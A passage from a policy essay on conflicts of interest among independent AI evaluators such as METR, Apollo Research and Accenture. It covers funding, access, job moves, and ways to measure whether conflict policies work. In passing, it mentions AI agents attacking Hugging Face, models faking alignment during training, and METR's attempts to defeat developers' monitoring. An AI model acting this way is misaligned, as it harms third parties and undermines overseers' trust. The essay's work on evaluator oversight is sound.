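The evaluators also publish together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has 48 authors, including staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Co-authoring a paper with that many people is weak evidence of friendship, since editors in Liu and colleagues' study showed no reliable favour towards people they had worked with in teams of that size. Co-authorship is also not a tie to a developer, but it makes it harder to treat these organisations as strangers who could review each other's conflicts.

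### Ties that one person's recusal cannot remove

A joint paper belongs to the person who wrote it. Other ties belong to everyone at an evaluator, whoever carries out the work.

| Tie to the developer | Who has it | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper or past job | one member of staff | a colleague |
| Fees, or donations from its shareholders | the whole organisation | an organisation with different funding |
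| Need for access to its future models | every organisation that wants to test them | perhaps a public body with a legal right of access |

A journal editor rarely has the ties in the last two rows. Open-access publishers usually charge a fee for each paper they accept, which gives them a reason to accept more papers, but the fee is the same whether or not the author is the editor's friend. Authors don't normally fund the editor's salary or decide whether the editor will work again. The journal studies therefore don't show what a recusal rule would do about such ties.

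### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

The clearest commercial tie is between Anthropic and Accenture. In September 2026 they announced a partnership in which Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads work that includes testing Anthropic's models and safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Anthropic pays for this work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

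Accenture also had a large business relationship with Anthropic before becoming an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Claude. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). Stanciuc noted that by September 2026, Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

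Accenture therefore has two reasons to avoid a damaging report. It could lose future evaluation work, and its consultants could find it harder to sell services built on Claude. Moving an individual consultant to another project would remove neither reason. Accenture could keep its evaluators apart from its sales staff and stop managers from linking evaluators' pay to sales of Claude, but both groups would still work for the same company.

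The arrangement seems to fail the standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day, which rules out evaluators with other significant commercial business with frontier companies. A month later, Anthropic set out its own test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it meets this test, because it has clients in many industries and could survive without Anthropic. But a consultant whose job is to sell Claude depends on Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does.

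A big firm with many clients can still give in to one of them. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron, an energy company it audited, to avoid upsetting a client that also paid it millions in consulting fees. Enron is an extreme case, and one scandal isn't enough to estimate how often consulting work corrupts audits, but it shows why Accenture's size alone isn't a sufficient answer.

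Accenture also has the advantage of not relying on the same donors as the nonprofit evaluators, so whatever makes it lenient is less likely to affect METR at the same time. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts other developers' models. Bringing in commercial firms makes the pool larger and more varied, but it also introduces commercial ties that most of the nonprofits don't have.

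### Paying evaluators from a common fund

The Gujarat trial paid auditors from a central pool. Tech Policy Press' plan for an AI Assessment Fund has the same main feature, as the fund rather than the developer would choose and pay the evaluator. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When the plan was proposed in July 2025, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

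An independent nonprofit would manage the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to move to another developer after a set period, so that none became too attached to one company. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

But every evaluator would depend on money from the industry as a whole. That might not affect a report on one model, but it could discourage evaluators from concluding that all the leading companies were taking unacceptable risks. The fund's managers would need enough independence to keep supporting an evaluator that said so. Government funding would avoid reliance on the industry, though it could give politicians influence over the findings.

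Rotation is also harder in a small pool. An evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, and its replacement has to learn them from scratch. If only three organisations can assess a particular risk, and two of them have worked with the developer recently, rotation leaves the fund only one to choose.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Evaluators that refuse fees can still have an indirect financial tie through their donors. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up or support evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a charity between the investor and the evaluator removes the investor's influence, and asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The post includes a diagram that traces the connections to public sources, but no figures for each donor's holdings.

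The dollar amounts matter a great deal, and a diagram that shows only who is connected to whom leaves them out. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $10 million and owns $1 billion of a developer's shares. A report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor as much as the whole gift. If the donor owned only $10 million of shares, the same fall would cost the donor $100,000.

The tie could also influence the evaluator less than the sums suggest. The evaluator may not know what its donors own. Many AI safety donors give because they think the technology is dangerous, and they may want harsh reports. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have transferred their shares to charitable vehicles. The transfer stops these donors from profiting personally, but a foundation with shares in an AI company can still give away more money when the shares rise, and some of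 that money may go to an evaluator.

Outsiders would find it useful to know what share of an evaluator's income comes from people with large holdings in the developers it assesses. Transluce's percentages for developers' current employees cover only part of that share.

### Control of access and redaction

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. The terms of October's embedded assessment gave METR some protection. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, though it kept the power to require some redactions.

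The right to publish protects METR's current report but does not guarantee that METR can write another, which gives it an incentive to be tactful. This incentive is strongest for organisations that do little besides evaluate frontier models. A university researcher who lost access to Anthropic could study something else, but METR would lose a large part of its purpose.

An author has much less power over a journal than a developer has over an evaluator. The author can send the next paper elsewhere, but a leading journal has plenty of other submissions. There are few frontier developers, so losing one matters more to an evaluator than losing one author does to PNAS. Developers can also choose between evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable evaluator. Guaranteeing an evaluator access for several years, whatever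 it found in its first report, would more directly weaken its incentive to please the developer.

### Evaluators who later join the developer

The best evidence on how the prospect of a future job affects evaluators comes from credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a company or security is to default. Their analysts sometimes go to work for a company they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. It found that the analysts had inflated their ratings of their future employers, but found no evidence that they had inflated their ratings of other companies.

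The prospect of a better job can also make people more careful. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for investment banks. They had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time, which fits the idea that banks hire analysts with a good record. They were not more accurate on the small number of securities that came from their future employer.

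Rating analysts mostly assess companies that will never hire them. AI evaluators repeatedly assess the same few developers, which are also among the most likely employers for people with their skills. A larger share of an AI evaluator's work may therefore involve assessing a future employer, which is where rating analysts did worst. However, a developer that wants competent safety researchers may prefer to hire someone who found real problems, so a job offer could reward rigour.

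American accounting law deals with such moves by disqualifying the audit firm. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior accounting officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A company that hires a member of its audit team into one of these jobs too soon must therefore find another firm, which is a serious deterrent because listed companies must have an audit.

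The same rule could backfire in AI, where many assessments are still voluntary. If a developer hired METR's lead evaluator, METR could not evaluate that developer's models for a year, and a developer that wanted less scrutiny might welcome that. The rule would work better if the developer also had to bring in another qualified evaluator before releasing its next model.

Rating agencies have a duty that would be easier to copy. Since the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, when an analyst leaves to join a company they helped rate in the previous year, the agency must review whether the conflict influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. When a staff member joins a developer, an AI evaluator could ask someone else to recheck that person's work from the previous year. This would cover work affected by undeclared job talks, without reducing the number of people available for the next assessment.

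Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from a developer to an auditor and for those moving the other way. Making new arrivals wait does more harm in a small field, because former employees bring knowledge that evaluators badly need. It does less harm if the ban covers only the old employer. Someone who left OpenAI last month could then start by evaluating Google's models, although old loyalties might make them harsher on a rival.

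### The case for closeness

Distance from developers doesn't guarantee a better evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss serious risks. In Apollo's view, such testers could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before release, and the risk depends partly on things outsiders can't see, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

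Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators with inside access can examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions. They also need to know how tests go wrong, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. People often learn this by working with developers.

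A simple calculation helps to compare the two approaches:

problems the public hears about = share the evaluator notices × share of those the evaluator reports

Suppose an outsider without ties notices 30% of serious problems and reports 95% of those, so the public learns of 28.5%. An embedded evaluator with friends at the company might notice 70% and report 70% of those, so the public learns of 49%. The embedded evaluator would have to withhold almost three-fifths of what they noticed before the public learned less from them than from the outsider. These numbers are invented, and real ones don't exist. The calculation also leaves out how readers interpret silence. They may take an embedded evaluator's silence as a sign that all is well, whereas they know that an outsider saw very little.

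Using several evaluators could reduce the harm from any one tie. If each of two evaluators had a 30% chance of playing down the same problem, and their reasons were unrelated, both would do so only 9% of the time. This requires evaluators to examine the same thing and be free of shared pressures. The four organisations at OpenAI mostly examine different things, since each has its own task, and they share the wish for future access to OpenAI. An evaluator with different donors, habits learned from a different employer and no plans to return would give the most useful second opinion, even if it knew less.

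Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. These arrangements could also cover recusals, much as a guest editor steps in when a journal's editor has a conflict. For example, Transluce might lend METR a specialist for two weeks. Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Someone other than the evaluator's own managers would then judge conflicts.

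### Where the journal results are too hopeful or too gloomy

The fall in ties at PNAS after 2011 overstates what a similar ban could achieve in AI, because PNAS had other editors to turn to. On editorial boards, 70% of papers had a better-matched editor without ties, but an evaluator with a few dozen staff is unlikely to find such a replacement as often. Recusal would either deprive it of more expertise than a journal loses or leave the work undone. Managers who know this may be tempted to decide that a tie is harmless.

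The results understate how well third-party evaluators could comply. PNAS relied on its editors, mostly volunteers with other jobs, to remember their own co-authors across thousands of submissions from around the world. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026 and assesses only a few developers. One person could list every employee's past jobs and joint papers with those companies in a few days, and METR knows in advance which company it will assess next. It also employs its evaluators, so it can change their duties or stop them from starting joint papers with a company they may soon assess.

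The loss of expertise could also be smaller than the editorial model implies, because a team can divide the work. A journal usually relies on one handling editor, who either takes the paper or recuses. On an evaluation team of six, a former OpenAI employee could explain how the company's training works while colleagues without ties design the tests and write the conclusions.

A ban on recent collaborators might therefore work better at an AI evaluator than it did at PNAS, if the evaluator checked for ties itself and had a replacement for anyone excluded. The ban would cover only ties between individuals, so Accenture would still sell services built on Claude, and METR would still need Anthropic's permission to come back.

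## How the effect of an evaluator's policy could be measured

Researchers could test whether a conflict policy changes behaviour at AI evaluators by adapting the before-and-after method that Liu and colleagues used for journals. It is uncertain whether anyone has already compared declaration or action rates at an AI evaluator before and after a policy took effect. A study that did so would have five steps:

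1. List every evaluation that the chosen organisations have published, with the developer, the date work began, and the names and roles of the staff.
2. Search for ties between those people and the developer, using sources other than the evaluator's own declarations.
3. Record whether the evaluator disclosed each tie, and whether anyone acted on it.
4. Calculate both rates for the periods before and after the policy took effect.
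5. Do the same for evaluators without a policy, and subtract their change.

The start date matters more than the publication date because managers choose the team at the start. An evaluation that began in October 2025 and came out in January 2026 belongs to the period before AEF-1, even though the evaluators could have filled in the AEF-1 checklist.

### Finding and coding the ties

Researchers could find joint papers by searching OpenAlex, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media research. CVs and personal websites list past jobs, system cards credit outside contributors, and some evaluators publish their funding. Evaluators also announce new staff. In its progress report for autumn 2025, for example, METR welcomed an economist whose last job was at OpenAI.

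A search may miss more ties to some companies than to others. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years of funding, Google for 32% and Microsoft for 8%. Meta may have funded these editors more often. But if an evaluator moved from testing one developer's models to another's, the share of ties that researchers found could change without a change in staff behaviour.

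Two separate searches give a rough estimate of how many ties both have missed:

estimated total = ties found by search A × ties found by search B ÷ ties found by both

Suppose a search of CVs finds 30 ties, a search of system cards and company announcements finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 50 (30 × 20 ÷ 12). The searches found 38 different ties, so they probably missed about 12. The estimate assumes that a tie found in one source is no more likely than any other tie to appear in the second. People who publicise their careers tend to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher than 50.

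Researchers should code disclosure and action separately, because an evaluator can disclose a tie and also move the person who has it to other work. They also need an "unknown" code, because an evaluator may have used a safeguard that its report doesn't mention. Suppose there are 20 ties, of which 3 led to recusal, 12 led to no action and 5 have unknown outcomes. The action rate is then between 15% (3/20) and 40% (8/20). Coding the unknown cases as "no action" would make a policy look effective even if it only led evaluators to report safeguards they had always used.

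The last step is a subtraction:

effect = change at evaluators with a policy − change at evaluators without one

If the declaration rate rose from 30% to 60% in the first group and from 25% to 40% in the second, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. The other 15 points of the first group's rise would probably reflect something that affected both groups, such as press attention.

### Policy dates and a rough count of evaluations

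AEF-1 has the clearest release date, 4 December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the event page for the Forum's public launch in San Diego, advertised a new standard and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. METR staff helped write AEF-1, so they knew its contents before its release and may have started following it early. To account for this, researchers could leave out evaluations that began within a few months of the release.

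The evaluators' policies are harder to date. Apollo Research published its norms on 26 November 2025, but they summarise an internal policy that may be older. Transluce gives only the date of its latest update, 3 November 2026. METR's online summary of its conflict policy has no date. Archived copies of these pages could narrow the dates, as they did for PNAS and PLOS, but they can't show when an organisation told its staff about a rule.

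METR has published enough work for a rough count. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 13 of them from before AEF-1. The table adds METR's autumn 2026 summaries on Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and other assessments from its list of updates and home page.

| METR's published work | Before 4 December 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of models | 13 | 4 |
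| Reviews of a developer's risk report or methods | 2 | 4 |
| Attempts to defeat a developer's internal monitoring | 0 | 2 |
| Company-wide risk assessments and incident investigations | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 13 |

The count leaves out models for which METR posted results on a dashboard without a full report. The earlier and later totals are similar, but the type of work changed. Most of the earlier evaluations tested a model's capabilities, and three of them, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no contact with the developer. Most of the later work examined a developer's claims, staff or systems. This requires closer contact with the developer, so ties could become more common for reasons unrelated to any policy.

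### How many evaluations a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means that a policy with no effect would appear to have one 5% of the time. For two periods of equal size, the number of evaluations needed in each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

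Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the policy, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For journals, the rate is the share of papers whose editor had recently collaborated with an author. For AI evaluators, it could be the share of evaluations in which someone took part despite a tie that nobody had disclosed or acted on. The figures in the second column are for a design that adds a control group of the same size, whose rate stays at p₁.

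| Fall in the rate | Needed in each period | Needed in each period and group, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10.32% to 8.49% (the PNAS result) | about 4,000 | about 8,300 |
| 40% to 30% | about 350 | about 730 |
| 40% to 15% | about 46 | about 106 |

A drop as small as the one at PNAS would be impossible to detect among AI evaluators, because they have published far fewer than 4,000 evaluations. A fall from 40% to 15% could be detected with 46 evaluations in each period, or 49 using a slightly different version of the formula, if several organisations pooled their records. Adding controls more than doubles the number needed in each period.

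METR's record is too short on its own. With 15 evaluations before AEF-1 and 13 after it, a study would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 15% in the share of evaluations with unaddressed ties. Because the number of earlier evaluations is fixed at 15, even an unlimited number of later ones would raise that chance to only about 50%. If none of the 13 later evaluations had unaddressed ties, the true rate for that period could still plausibly be as high as 21%.

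These calculations treat each evaluation as a separate piece of evidence, but the same people work on one after another. If a researcher with an old job at OpenAI takes part in five evaluations of OpenAI's models, the five results partly repeat each other. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of evaluations by each team and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With five evaluations per team and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, which raises the number of evaluations from 46 to about 100.

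The number of organisations also matters, because a policy applies to a whole organisation. Suppose three evaluators adopt a policy and three don't, and the three adopters show the largest improvements. There are 20 ways to choose three organisations out of six, so if the policy did nothing, this result would still occur by chance one time in 20. More evaluations by the same six organisations would not change that probability.

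Even three suitable controls may be hard to find. Many established evaluators belong to the Forum that issued AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish a conflict policy. Those outside the Forum include consulting firms new to the field and government institutes with civil service rules, and neither group closely resembles METR.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem at PNAS by using older collaborations, which the new rule didn't cover, as the control. If an evaluator barred staff with joint papers from the past 24 months, papers 25 to 48 months old could be the control in the same way. None of the current policies has such a cut-off. Apollo's rule covers financial interests but not joint papers, so co-authors could be the control group. However, an outsider can't see who owns shares, and so would have no one to compare the co-authors with.

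### Obstacles that better records would remove

Step 1 fails if an evaluator doesn't name its staff. METR (2026) named nobody in its June summary on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR lists more than 20 technical staff on its website, but doesn't identify which of them worked on that evaluation. Using only the reports that name people could mislead, because those people may differ from the rest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent industry ties for about 30% of the 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named, but could not check the anonymous ones. Evaluators could solve the problem by listing contributors and their roles in every report. Where staff need anonymity, the evaluator could instead publish how many contributors had each kind of tie.

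Developers' control over publication can remove whole evaluations from the sample. According to METR, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol's risks that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the review changed no conclusions. But if a developer blocked a report, researchers might never learn that the evaluation had taken place. A public register could prevent this if evaluators entered each project when work began and later recorded whether the developer had redacted or blocked the report. Contracts could also exempt conflict statements from the developer's review, since details such as an evaluator's past papers are not trade secrets.

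Evaluators often adopt several reforms together, and AEF-1 combines rules on conflicts with rules on access and transparency. If staff had always told their managers about ties, and the evaluator began publishing this information when it adopted AEF-1, the public declaration rate would jump even though staff behaviour had not changed. To separate a change in behaviour from a change in publication, researchers would need yearly counts of private declarations from before and after the new rule, and a dated copy of each version of the policy. It would also help if evaluators introduced new conflict rules a few months apart from other reforms.

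Declarations can also increase because an evaluator has hired more people from AI companies. To correct for this, it could publish a yearly count of all known ties between its staff and developers, including those it considers harmless.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, notes that the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority publish their experts' declarations of interest. The food agency's declarations go back five years and cover jobs, investments, research funding and advisory roles. AI evaluators could easily add joint papers to that list.

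### A log of recusals

Successful recusals are the hardest part of the action rate to observe. METR promises to disclose only unmitigated conflicts, and neither Transluce nor Apollo promises a public record of recusals. A public log could record recusals without naming anyone, as in this invented example.

| Project | Tie | Age of the tie | Who raised it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | joint paper | 14 months | the staff member | stayed on, but did not write the conclusions |
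| A | past job | 30 months | a manager | moved to another project |
| B | job talks | current | the staff member | left the project halfway through |
| C | joint paper | 40 months | a manager | no action |
| D | none found | – | – | – |

The log lists four ties. Staff declared two of them, and three of the four led to a safeguard. If an outside search found no others, the declaration rate would be 50% and the action rate 75%. The entry for project D is useful because it distinguishes an evaluation without known ties from one that nobody checked. The log also has to include people whom managers considered for a project but didn't assign, since a recusal at that stage would otherwise go unrecorded.

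Privacy is hard to protect in an organisation with a few dozen staff, because colleagues and the developer could easily guess who had been talking to the developer about a job. To reduce this risk, an evaluator could publish the log once a year, leave out project names and combine rare kinds of tie into one category. An outside reviewer could check the totals against the full version.

An evaluator that plans to tighten its policy should start its log at least several months before the new rule takes effect, or reconstruct older cases from its files, so that it has a baseline for comparison. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, so researchers could ask all of them for anonymous totals.

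### Tests that could be planned in advance

A small experiment could measure the effect of a new declaration form without waiting for dozens of evaluations. An evaluator would give a randomly chosen half of its staff a form with a general request to declare conflicts, and the other half a form with specific questions about joint papers, past jobs and job talks. Researchers would then compare the answers with an outside record of ties. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise in the declaration rate from 40% to 80% takes about 20 ties in each group, or somewhat more if a few people have most of the ties. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026 and has worked with at least five developers, so a tie could exist in about 175 pairs of employee and developer. Staff might discuss the forms, which would make the difference look smaller. The experiment also wouldn't measure recusals.

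To test recusals, the AI Evaluator Forum could introduce a ban on recent collaborators at six of its twelve members, chosen by lot, and at the other six a year later. There are 924 ways to choose six members out of twelve, so luck would be much less likely to explain a clear difference than it is with six organisations. However, members that do few evaluations would contribute little data, and some members might refuse to let a lottery decide the timing.

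European rules could provide another test. In March 2026 the European Commission drafted a regulation on the outside experts it may appoint to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission would consider an expert's links to developers over the previous 12 months, but experts wouldn't have to declare conflicts. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, recommended public declarations covering three years. Because qualified people are scarce, he also proposed that past ties should not restrict anyone until 2 August 2028. After that date, his proposal would automatically exclude any expert who had a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months.

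Under that timetable, researchers would have at most about two years of public declarations before a ban began on a known date. They could count how often experts with recent ties took part before and after the ban, and use experts with ties 13 to 36 months old as a control, since the ban would not automatically exclude them. Advance notice could still make the result less clear if experts left their industry jobs a year early to qualify.
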